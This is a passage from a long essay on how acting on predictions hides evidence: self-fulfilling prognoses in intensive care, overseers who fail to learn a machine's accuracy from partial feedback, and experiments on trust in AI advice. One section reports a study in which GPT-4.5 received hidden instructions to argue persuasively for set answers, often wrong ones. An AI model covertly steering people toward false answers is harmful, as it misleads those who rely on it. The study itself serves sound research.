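A rise in AUC doesn't always mean harm, either. Suppose no one at another hospital was getting a drug, and 60 of 100 patients in one group survived, compared with 40 of 100 in the other. The hospital then gives the drug to the group with the better prospects, and survival there rises to 80. The AUC again goes from 0.60 to 0.71, but this time 20 more people live. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list every combination, which the table below condenses.

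| Outcome the model predicts | Patients treated under the new policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Those with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | Those with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
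| Bad, such as a heart attack | Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers the good infection alert. Suppose the ward also has 100 patients whom the alert doesn't flag, and 20 of them fall ill. If nobody acts on the alert, 40 of the flagged patients fall ill, and the AUC is 0.62. If doctors treat the flagged patients, 20 patients in each group fall ill, and the AUC falls to 0.50. The alert has prevented 20 illnesses, but it now ranks patients no better than chance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this case "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital might withdraw such a model because of its poor score.

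### Calibration before and after

Hospitals also check a model's calibration, which is whether its probabilities match the observed rates. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 40% risk, 40% of them have the outcome. This check would catch the radiotherapy model, which predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% now survive. But it would also count against the good infection alert, which predicts that 40% of patients will become ill when only 20% do.

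Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it has left the outcomes unchanged. In their setting, the change in each group's outcome rate is:

new rate − old rate = (new treatment − old treatment) × effect of treatment

Each group is either treated or not. If the model was calibrated before and is still calibrated afterwards, the same prediction equals both the group's old outcome rate and its new one, so the rate did not change. So either the group's treatment stayed the same, or it changed but had no effect on that rate.

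They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. This is a little too strong, because the theorem concerns only the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the cancer centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from the patients with slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed the same in both groups, and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

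### How far the proof reaches

One convincing case is enough to prove that a harmful model can have a good AUC, so the simplicity of the setting does little to weaken the proof. The paper's simulations also suggest that such cases don't require extreme treatment effects. In some simulations, the AUC of a harmful model rose by more than 0.1.

The table is more fragile because it assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, so only one group's treatment changes. In practice, doctors usually treated some patients in each group. Suppose they had treated half of each, and the treatment helps everyone equally. If they now treat all the patients with good prospects and none of the others, the first group improves, the second gets worse, and the AUC rises. Whether more patients live depends on the sizes of the groups, which the AUC doesn't measure. The table also assumes that the mix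 of patients stays the same and that doctors follow the threshold exactly, which isn't true whenever they override it.

The calibration result also depends on the feature having only two values. With richer data, a model may give the same score to patients who respond differently to treatment. If the new policy helps half of them and hurts the other half equally, their average outcome doesn't change, so the model stays calibrated even though the policy harms some patients.

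Van Amsterdam and colleagues present the table as a way to work out afterwards whether a model did harm. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models, and prefer trials that give the model to some caregivers but not others.

### Two loops in intensive care

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps a hospital decide who gets ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine outside the body does the work of the lungs. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. Trained on records from 2015 to 2020, the model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, these patients therefore don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, their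 predicted survival falls to 0%.

The retrained model may summarize its data well, but the 9% comes from a period when some of these patients could still have ECMO, and the 0% from one when none could. Someone who reads the 0% as the chance of surviving with ECMO will think the original exclusion was even more justified than it seemed. If ECMO improves in the meantime, so that 30% of these patients could now survive with it, the hospital's records will not show it.

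Their second example shows the opposite effect. A model predicts which patients with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and in many patients the blood pressure never drops. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk. Balcarcel and colleagues note that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may look the least accurate, so clinicians may stop trusting them.

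They recommend measuring how often clinicians follow the model, since poor apparent accuracy together with high adherence could be a sign of success. But high adherence alone doesn't show that the model helped. In the opening example, doctors acted on all 100 infection alerts, and the alert could still have been useless. Low adherence is more informative, because if doctors mostly ignored the warnings and few patients fell ill, treatment can't be the main reason.

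### Treating against a hopeless prognosis

Suppose doctors in the ECMO example override the exclusion for 10 transplant patients, and 3 survive. That result is about six times as likely if the true survival rate with ECMO is 30% as if it is 9%. If the doctors instead follow the exclusion, all 10 die without ECMO whichever rate is true, so their deaths are no evidence about what the treatment could have done. The 3 survivors refute a prediction of 0%, but the doctors probably chose the 10 strongest candidates, so the result is weaker evidence about the remaining patients.

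Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, see the same value in such cases. They worry that software that learns from the results of its own futility judgements will make self-fulfilling prophecies worse, and they suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier judgements influenced. They add that, with enough data, it may be possible to identify the patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction.

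The ECMO figures are only an illustration, but withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest creates the same problem in real data. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had limited treatment or something else, such as organ failure, had intervened. Researchers have often counted patients like these as poor outcomes, so a model trained on that data mostly learns when doctors tend to limit treatment. Good accuracy on the remaining patients is little evidence that a model's predictions for the 1,429 are right, because models with similar AUCs on the remaining patients gave quite different probabilities for the 1,429.

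In a German study, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well. In the first week, 24 patients had lacked normal pupil and eyelid reflexes, a recognised sign of a poor outcome, yet 5 of them were among the 33. If doctors had withdrawn life support from all 24 because of that sign, all of them would probably have died, and the sign would have appeared to be correct every time.

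But the study also supports some of the pessimism. Of the 16 patients with at least two bad signs within 14 days, none recovered well. In a group this small, that would happen almost one time in five even if the true rate of good recovery were 10%. However, Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal was rare or absent, that also found no good recoveries among patients with two recommended signs. A forecast can therefore be right about a patient's chances even when acting on it leads to the patient's death.

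The main gap in the German evidence is the 39 patients whom the study excluded because doctors had withdrawn life support early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly under continued care, and 27 of the 30 with complete data had at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome, according to a statistical model. This makes it less likely that many of them could have recovered, but the inference applies results from patients under continued care to people who were often more severely injured.

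There is more reason to doubt early pessimism about brain haemorrhage. *Acute care of spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* cites an analysis of two large trials in which more than 40% of patients with severe disability after 30 days had recovered good function within a year. *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment* cites a registry of over 500 patients who received maximal treatment, 45% of whom had a favourable outcome at 12 months. These patients may have had better prospects than those from whom doctors withdrew treatment. A better test comes from the few cases in which doctors continued treatment for reasons unrelated to prognosis. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, mentions documented cases in which doctors postponed withdrawal to allow for organ donation and the patient went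 on to recover well. These patients were probably less selected for good prospects than those whom doctors choose to keep treating.

### Overrides that remove the evidence for themselves

An override can also remove the evidence that it was needed. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because, in the past, they had received intensive hospital care and done well.

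Suppose the model recommends sending home a patient with asthma, but her doctor overrides it and admits her. The patient gets intensive care and recovers. The record then shows that the model predicted survival and the patient survived, so the override looks needlessly cautious. If the doctor had followed the recommendation and the patient had died, the death would have counted as an error by the model. A doctor who is better at spotting these patients therefore makes the model look more accurate and herself look less necessary.

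## How an overseer can fail to learn which is better

Suppose an overseer is right 70% of the time. She gets a new machine that is right either 80% or 50% of the time, and she considers both equally likely. She finds out whether a recommendation was right only when she follows it. The machine's expected accuracy is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%, so if she wants the best result in the current case, she relies on her own judgement. This gives her no new evidence about the machine, so she makes the same choice in the next case and never follows the machine. If it is right 80% of the time, she makes 30 mistakes in every 100 cases instead of 20.

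Her 65% estimate is fair given what she knows, and she has no prejudice against machines. She is stuck because she makes the best choice for one case at a time. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) describes the general problem. People who choose only for themselves will at first take only the option with the higher expected reward, so nobody tries the other one.

### What a trial is worth

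Now suppose she follows the machine for 20 cases and continues only if it is right in at least 14 of them. She expects it to be right 5 percentage points less often than she is, so the trial adds one mistake on average. The good machine passes this test 91% of the time and the bad one 6% of the time. Averaged over both possibilities, each later decision is about 4 percentage points more likely to be right, so after about 25 more cases the trial has prevented as many mistakes as it added. Over 1,000 more cases it prevents about 40. A trial of one case would be too short, because one correct recommendation raises the probability that she has the good machine from 50% to only 62%, and she needs more than 67% before following it looks better than relying on herself.

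Higher stakes multiply the trial's harm and its benefit equally, so they don't change this calculation. But they make the trial harder to justify to the first 20 patients, who bear the harm for the sake of later patients.

The benefit of experimenting may even go to other doctors' patients. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a long line of people choosing between two options with unknown success rates. Each person sees everyone's earlier results, makes a few decisions in a row, and acts in their own interest. They have some reason to experiment early in their turn, but there is always some chance that the whole line gives up on the better option after a limited number of tries, and the expected total loss grows in proportion to time. Doctors who rotate through a ward and share its records would be in a similar position. The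 paper also cites research in which people who never experiment on purpose still learn well, for example because their cases are varied enough. An overseer with a wide mix of patients may get some of this variety without seeking it.

A hospital could also try to hide the experiments. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes an adviser who recommends the less promising option in a small, random share of cases without revealing which recommendations are trials. If the share is small enough, people have reason to comply, because the adviser may instead have seen evidence that favours that option. However, the method works only if results from the familiar option could make the other one look better. The overseer in the example already knows that she is right 70% of the time, so no result of her own could raise the machine's expected 65%. Someone would have to order the trial or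 check some cases at random.

A trial can also mislead the overseer, and she will discover the mistake only if it leads her to keep using the machine. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) calls this asymmetry the hot stove effect and proves that it remains even when a bad impression makes people use something less rather than stop using it. In one of his examples, learners try something whose true average value is zero. They try it twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative, and 59% of them end up with a negative average. Learners who use Bayes' rule are right on average, but most still end up too pessimistic.

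Someone who experiments optimally can end up in the same position. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) considers a decision-maker who weighs the value of information correctly and faces an unlikely bad outcome. Either she experiments forever and learns the outcome's true probability, or she stops experimenting and overestimates it.

Computer scientists study a related problem called "apple tasting", in which the learner finds out the truth about a case only after classifying it as positive. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) consider problems in which one of the available rules is always right. With full feedback, a good learner's mistakes either stay below a fixed limit or grow in proportion to the number of cases. With apple-tasting feedback, there is a third possibility, in which mistakes that full feedback would keep below a fixed limit instead grow with the square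 root of the number of cases.

### A doctor who learns from her biopsies

The overseer in the 70% example gets evidence about the machine only when she follows it. The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model gets more evidence, because every biopsy shows whether the machine was right about that patient, regardless of whose opinion led to it. She can still fail to learn whether she or the machine is better.

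Each patient has cancer with probability p, the prevalence. The doctor and the machine each read the scan as positive or negative. The doctor knows her own sensitivity and specificity. The machine is one of two types. The better type has sensitivity αB and specificity βB, and the worse type has αW and βW. She knows these four figures but not which type she has, and she assigns probability b to the better type. She orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer, given both readings and her belief b, is at least r, the action threshold. When the two readings disagree, she would follow the machine's if she knew it was the better type and her own if she knew it was the worse type.

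Suppose the better type has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and the worse type has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8. The doctor's own figures are 0.8 and 0.85, 15% of patients have cancer, and she orders a biopsy at a risk of 20% or more. Bayes' rule then gives three ranges of belief:

- If b is above 63%, she follows the machine in every disagreement.
- If b is below 39%, she follows her own reading in every disagreement.
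- In between, she orders a biopsy only if both readings are positive.

With other figures, she may instead order a biopsy in the middle range if either reading is positive.

After each biopsy she updates b. When the machine has flagged the patient and the biopsy finds cancer, she multiplies the odds on the better type by αB/αW = 9/7, because the better type flags more cancers. When the machine has flagged the patient and the biopsy finds no cancer, she multiplies the odds by (1 − βB)/(1 − βW) = 1/2, because the better type gives half as many false alarms. The log odds therefore rise by 0.251 or fall by 0.693. If she does not order a biopsy, she leaves b unchanged.

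The log-odds follow a random walk, a sequence of chance steps whose average size determines where it goes in the long run. While she follows the machine, the average step per patient is:

average step = p × α × ln(αB/αW) + (1 − p) × (1 − β) × ln((1 − βB)/(1 − βW))

Here α and β are the machine's true sensitivity and specificity. The first term is positive and comes from confirmed cancers, while the second is negative and comes from false alarms. Confirmed cancers are more common when prevalence is high, so the average step is positive above a threshold prevalence and negative below it. For the better machine, the two terms cancel when 0.226p = 0.069(1 − p), so the threshold pB is about 0.235. For the worse machine, they cancel when 0.176p = 0.139(1 − p), so pW is about 0.441.

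De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that these two thresholds determine what the doctor eventually believes.

| True type | Prevalence | In the example | Belief in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Above pB | Above 23.5% | She becomes certain that the machine is better |
| Better | At or below pB | 23.5% or less | Her belief swings for ever |
| Worse | At or below pW | 44.1% or less | She becomes certain that the machine is worse |
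| Worse | Above pW | Above 44.1% | She becomes certain, but possibly of the wrong answer |

With these figures, she is sure to learn the truth about either machine only if between 23.5% and 44.1% of patients have cancer.

When the machine is the better type and prevalence is 15%, the average step while she follows it is about −0.025, so over 100 patients her odds that it is the better type fall by a factor of about 12. She starts to doubt the machine even though it is performing exactly as well as the better type should. When b drops below 63%, she stops deferring to it, and the average step becomes positive, at about +0.018. Her confidence recovers, she follows the machine again, and the false alarms lower her confidence again. The machine is better than she is at both detecting cancer and clearing healthy patients, but someone watching her might conclude that the two have complementary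 strengths and that she knows when to use each.

At a prevalence of 50%, the worse machine creates the opposite problem. Suppose the doctor orders a biopsy when the risk is 50% or more, so that she follows the machine in every disagreement if b is above 69%. The average step is then about +0.019, and she becomes more confident in a machine that is worse than she is. Below 69% the average step is negative, so if chance pushes b below that level early on, she will probably go on to reject the machine. But if she starts out 90% sure that the machine is the better type, she has at least an even chance of following it forever. Following it leads to 50 more missed cancers and 25 more needless biopsies per 1,000 patients than relying on her own judgment.

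What she learns depends on whose recommendation decides the biopsies. If the hospital required her always to follow the better machine at 15% prevalence, she would become certain that it was the worse one. If she always followed her own reading and looked up the machine's recommendation after each biopsy, she would learn the truth at any prevalence, because she would biopsy some patients the machine had cleared and some it had flagged. This last result assumes that the doctor and the machine make their errors independently. In practice, the cancers she notices are probably easier than average for the machine too, so its record on them would make it look more accurate than it is.

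The action threshold r also matters, even though it doesn't appear in the formulas for pB and pW, because the model's assumption about disagreements holds only for some values of r. For this doctor at 15% prevalence, r has to be between about 13% and 26%. If she ordered a biopsy at a risk of 5%, she would biopsy everyone whom either reading flagged, and her opinion of the machine would not affect any patient.

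### Overseers who mistrust the machine

De Véricourt and Gurkan add mistrust to the model in two ways. In one version, the doctor gives her own reading extra weight in each decision. She needs a higher opinion of the machine before she follows it, but pB and pW stay the same as long as the extra weight is moderate. The same learning failures remain because they depend on what happens while she follows the machine, and this kind of mistrust affects only when she follows it.

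In the other version, the doctor overweights the machine's errors when she updates her belief, multiplying each downward step by a number μ greater than 1. This can help her. At 50% prevalence, she is certain to reject the worse machine eventually if μ is at least 1.27, and she can still recognise the better one if μ is no more than 2.00. A doctor who counts each error one and a half times therefore learns the truth in both cases, while an unbiased doctor may not. If μ is above 2.00, she may reject the better machine, and if it is above 3.26, she is certain to. At 15% prevalence, an unbiased doctor would keep changing her mind about the better machine, but a doctor with μ above 1.85 rejects it permanently.

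Some mistrust helps at 50% prevalence because the doctor otherwise ignores the cancers that the machine misses, which makes the worse machine look too good. But the right amount of mistrust depends on the prevalence and the accuracy of both types, so choosing it requires already knowing a good deal about the problem.

### What the patients without biopsies could tell her

All of these failures depend on the doctor learning nothing from patients who don't have a biopsy. She doesn't see their true condition, but she knows that the machine cleared them, and she knows how often each type of machine should clear people. If 15% of 1,000 patients have cancer, the better machine flags 220 people (135 with cancer and 85 without), while the worse one would flag 275 (105 with cancer and 170 without). If she counts the flags for 1,000 patients, she will have a good idea of which machine she has.

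Counting the flags reverses the false conclusion. Each cleared patient should raise the log-odds on the better type by ln(0.780/0.725), or about 0.073. This changes the average step for the better machine from −0.025 to +0.032. For the worse machine at 50% prevalence, the same correction changes the average step from +0.019 to −0.034. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in an appendix that a doctor who takes full account of the unchecked cases always learns the machine's type. In the two examples, she only needs to give those cases about 42% and 26% of their proper weight.

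She could reach the right answer from the biopsies alone. At 15% prevalence, biopsies should confirm cancer in 61% of the patients the better machine flags but only 38% of those the worse machine flags, so a 61% confirmation rate is good evidence that she has the better machine. She misses this because she asks how likely each machine was to flag a particular patient and doesn't account for seeing only flagged patients.

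In another version of the model, the doctor can become certain of the wrong answer. One type of machine is quick to flag, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the other is cautious, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. With the quick machine, she should order a biopsy only if both her reading and the machine's are positive, but with the cautious one, either is enough. If she biopsies only patients whom both have flagged, every result makes her more confident that the machine is quick. A confirmed cancer multiplies the odds by 9/7 and a false alarm multiplies them by 3, because the quick machine flags more patients with cancer and more without it. Only the patients the machine clears could change her mind, and she ignores them. At 15% prevalence, she always ends up certain that the machine is quick, even if it is cautious. If it is cautious, she misses 66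 of the 150 cancers among 1,000 patients, where the right rule would miss 9, though she also avoids 187 needless biopsies.

Laboratory experiments, which the next section covers, suggest that people often neglect how their evidence was selected, so the doctor may well ignore the unchecked cases. Even if she doesn't, correcting for them requires knowledge that few overseers have. *2-Step Agent* (2026) describes a simulated Bayesian user who corrects a false belief about a treatment's effect by learning from a machine's predictions, and notes that this works when all her other beliefs are correct. Suppose the doctor in the biopsy example has the better machine and 15% of patients have cancer, but she thinks 30% do. Biopsies confirm 61% of the machine's flags. At 30% prevalence, she would expect 60% from the worse machine and 79% from the better one. She would also expect either machine to flag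 about a third of patients, so the low number of flags surprises her but hardly helps her tell which machine she has. Even after counting the cleared patients, she drifts towards believing that she has the worse one.

### Missing results and misread results

Most failures in the biopsy model are therefore not self-confirming oversight, which requires results that fit the false and true beliefs equally well. Here the results usually favour the truth. When the doctor becomes certain that the worse machine is the better one, biopsies confirm 78% of its flags, but would confirm 90% if she were right. She misreads the evidence she has. The doctor who keeps changing her mind about the better machine doesn't qualify either, because she never settles on a false belief. Nor does the doctor who rejects the better machine because she exaggerates its errors, which is closer to confirmation bias. Better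 training in statistics could help all three.

An overseer who is right 70% of the time assumes that she does better than her machine, so she overrides it every time. If the machine is right 80% of the time, her assumption is false, but she can't learn this from her records because they contain only her own results. This meets the strict definition of self-confirming feedback. If the machine is right 50% of the time, her records are exactly the same, but her assumption is true and she loses nothing by overriding.

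The doctor in the biopsy model can also end up in this position if she knows less than the model assumes. Suppose she follows the worse machine at 50% prevalence, keeps no record of her own readings, and knows neither the prevalence nor the machine's accuracy. For every 1,000 patients, she sees 350 confirmed cancers and 100 false alarms. A machine with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8 gives these numbers if half the patients have cancer, but so does a machine with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of about 0.84 if 39% have cancer. She can go on believing that the machine misses 39 cancers when it misses 150, and using Bayes' rule carefully won't correct her. The record was enough to tell the machines apart when there were only two possible machines and the prevalence was known, but two observed numbers can't determine the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity when all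 three are unknown.

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that this kind of error can persist even when people reason correctly and vary what they do. In one of their examples, a firm repeatedly chooses how much effort to put into an advertising campaign and learns from the results. Suppose it would sell 10 units with no campaign, each unit of effort adds 10 sales, and x units of effort cost x²/2. The best choice is 10 units of effort. But the firm believes that it would sell 26 units with no campaign and that each unit of effort adds 8 sales, so it chooses 8 units of effort. It expects to sell 26 + 8 × 8 = 90 units, which matches its actual average sales of 10 + 10 × 8 = 90. Kaji and colleagues call this match the no-surprise condition.

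Even small changes in the firm's beliefs change its choice, but as the firm becomes more confident, its choices vary less and it learns less from them. Under fairly general conditions, it almost certainly never learns the true effect of its advertising. An overseer who adjusts a recommended dose or price, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it, has a similar problem.

Valuing information does not solve this problem. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) proves that a firm which experiments whenever the information is worth the cost will still stop before it learns the truth, however patient it is, unless it gives next year's profits exactly as much weight as this year's. The result assumes a stable setting in which the firm learns only from its own choices, so outside data or a compulsory experiment could change it. The firm may also have little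 to gain from more experiments, since its false belief only lowers its profit from a possible 60 to 58. The overseer who never tries the 80% machine, by contrast, makes 50% more mistakes than she needs to.

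## What people learn about a machine from partial feedback

A lender's overly strict scoring system refuses 1,000 applicants, 950 of whom would have repaid. A loan officer reviews the refusals and approves 500. She tries to choose carefully but does no better than chance. Of the 500, 475 repay, and she concludes that she has a talent for spotting good customers whom the machine misses. The 500 she left out included another 475 good customers, but she never lent to them, so her record doesn't show that random picks would have done as well.

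Psychologists were describing this problem by the 1970s, when they asked why people stay confident in judgement that tests show to be poor. The success rate among chosen cases depends on how many good cases were available as well as on skill in choosing. Being chosen can also help a case succeed. A manager who gives her favourite recruits the best training will see them do well, whether or not she picked the right people.

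### How people fill in missing outcomes

Someone who never learns an outcome can ignore the case or guess how it would have turned out. In *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007), participants learned a simple decision task from selective and biased feedback, and their performance didn't suffer. Their memory of the task combined the outcomes they had seen with parts they had reconstructed from their general knowledge of it. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three later experiments, in some of which the participant's decision determined whether the outcome appeared. People seemed to store each missing outcome as the one they thought most likely.

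Filling in missing results with guesses works well when the guesses are good. But the doctor who overrode 100 of the system's 200 biopsy recommendations thought that almost none of those 100 patients had cancer. If she remembers them all as healthy, she will think the system was right about only the 40 patients whose biopsies confirmed cancer, or 20% of its recommendations. With the 15 cancers she missed, it was right about 27.5%. She will also count all 100 overrides as successes for her own judgement, so she can grow more confident every year without any new evidence.

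Esponda and Vespa (2018) gave people a harder problem in *Endogenous sample selection*. Participants' choices revealed useful data, but factors they couldn't observe biased those data. Anyone who understood the selection had all the information needed to correct for it, but almost no one did so optimally. Esponda and Vespa summarised each participant's behaviour as a threshold. Among participants whose threshold settled down, the average was 2.29 with selection and 1.90 in a comparison treatment without selection. Practice didn't close the gap, and the paper's supplement gives averages of 2.26 and 1.88 for all participants at the hundredth round.

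These results are compatible with those of Elwin and colleagues. Filling in outcomes from general knowledge does little harm if that knowledge also describes the hidden cases. It fails when the hidden cases differ because of something the person can't see, as is usual with overrides.

Knowing how evidence was selected helps people interpret it, but not always enough. In *What You See Is All There Is*, participants stated a first belief about an unknown number and then received further clues. The computer showed every clue on the same side of 100 as that first belief, but left out some of the clues on the other side. Participants were told this and could have inferred something from the missing clues, but many just averaged the ones they saw. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, found no such neglect when people had to estimate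 how common something was and knew the exact rule used to select their sample. When the rule was ambiguous, participants treated the sample as random and became more confident as it grew, even when the sample itself pointed to a selection problem.

An overseer falls between these conditions. She knows which cases she overrode, but usually doesn't know how the outcomes she can't see differ from the ones she can.

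### Advice with and without the answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on advice from AI chatbots. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how far participants would follow it after that record.

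Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table gives the share who adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation, in which it always disagreed with them.

| Fifth question | Correct answers shown | Chatbot right in all four earlier conversations | Right in half | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
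| One the participant was unsure about (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had right and was sure about (106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| One the participant had right and was sure about (97 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Participants who saw the answers learned something about the chatbot within four conversations. Among those who didn't see them, a chatbot that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right, and the difference (38% versus 48%) could easily be chance.

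The third row needs careful interpretation because the chatbot's final answer in that experiment was always false. Two-thirds of the people who had seen it be right four times gave up a correct answer they had been very sure of, compared with 38% of those who had the same four conversations but never saw the correct answers. Accurate feedback had taught the first group to trust a reliable source, which seems to have made them easier to mislead the one time it was wrong.

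Participants without feedback often resisted the chatbot's false arguments. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the chatbot that was always wrong won 53% of its disagreements, compared with 83% for the one that was always right. Participants also later rated it as wrong more often (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet they followed it just as readily in the fifth conversation. They had never found out that they were right to resist. An overseer who overrides a machine and never learns the result is in much the same position, since the disagreement alone doesn't show her which of them was wrong.

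The participants were students, and their chatbot was trying to persuade them, which most decision software doesn't do. But another 217 students in the third experiment received only a one-line recommendation, which is closer to what a loan officer or doctor sees. With feedback, 25% followed a recommendation from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 19% and 16% did. People followed these bare recommendations much less often than the chatbot's, but they still needed feedback to tell a good source from a bad one.

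### Judging a machine by agreement

Lu and Yin found in 2021 that people who can't see outcomes judge a model by how often it agrees with them, especially on cases where they feel sure. Jones and colleagues designed their experiments so that agreement was no guide to accuracy. The chatbot agreed with each participant in exactly half of the first four conversations, however accurate it was.

Outside the laboratory, agreement does carry some information. If an overseer is right with probability a, the machine is right with probability m, and they make their errors independently on yes-or-no cases, then:

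agreement rate = a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m)

An overseer who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate machine in 62% of cases and with a 60% accurate machine in 54%. If she judged machines by how often they agreed with her, over several hundred cases she would rate the better one higher. She could do this without knowing how any case turned out.

Judging a machine by how often it agrees with its overseer goes wrong when their errors aren't independent. If the overseer is right 70% of the time, a machine trained to copy her past decisions could agree with her in every case and still be right only 70% of the time. It would seem better than a machine that is right 95% of the time but errs independently of her, which would agree with her in only 68% of cases. Agreement also becomes less informative as the overseer's accuracy falls toward 50%, where she will agree with good and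 bad machines equally often. If she is right 55% of the time, she will agree with a machine that is right 80% of the time in 53% of cases and with one that is right 60% of the time in 51%, a difference she would be unlikely to notice.

An overseer who judges the machine by whether she agrees with it also counts every override against it. If she overrides 100 good recommendations, she counts them as 100 mistakes by the machine and becomes more willing to override the next recommendation.

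Numerical advice may be easier to judge without feedback than a yes or no. Jones and colleagues mention an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which people guessed the dates of historical events and adjusted to the quality of their advisers without seeing the answers. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is clearly unreliable. People could also spot a machine's error if it recommended an absurd dose, but they couldn't tell a wrong "no biopsy" from a right one by the recommendation alone.

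### Explanations that nobody can check

Few experiments on human–AI decisions let people learn from outcomes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. Participants were told the correct answer after each case in only 10 of them. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, so these studies are a poor basis for conclusions about an overseer who has used the same system for years.

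The re-analysis compares each human–AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. The difference is in standard deviations, and zero means the team did as well as its better member.

| Studies in which the machine explained its advice | Team's result against its better member | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback (148 comparisons) | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With outcome feedback (24 comparisons) | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

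In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the machine is. This is plausible because an explanation can make both good and bad advice more convincing, and only people who see results can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

The evidence for it is correlational, however. None of the 74 studies compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't. Researchers probably include feedback when a task has quick and clear answers, and teams may do better on such tasks even without feedback. The direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies. But the 24 comparisons that combine explanations with feedback come from at most 10 studies, and their interval includes zero.

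Overseers who don't receive outcomes may look for evidence themselves. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that its answers were usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from the model. The two groups got 73% and 74% of the questions right. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done slightly better by accepting every one.

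When the model was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and more confident again after their research. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. They treated this as support for the answer, although finding no contradiction in twenty minutes of searching an unfamiliar field is weak evidence that none exists. They were partly neglecting missing evidence, as participants in the selection experiments did. The research still had some value, because participants moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

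The same paper re-examines an earlier experiment in which people who chatted with a language model outperformed both the model alone and unassisted people. On factual questions, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the model were right more often. That fits a strategy of answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. It can improve a team's score without anyone catching a mistake in the model's reasoning, but it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

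People do respond to a machine that contradicts them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people each looked at 160 photographs and judged whether the person shown was over 21. For each photograph, they gave a probability, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their answer. They revised most when the recommendation contradicted a firm opinion, and barely at all when it confirmed one. The pattern was the same whether or not they knew how accurate the AI was. These revisions were about single photographs, so they don't show what participants came to believe about the AI.

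### Learning the wrong lesson about oneself

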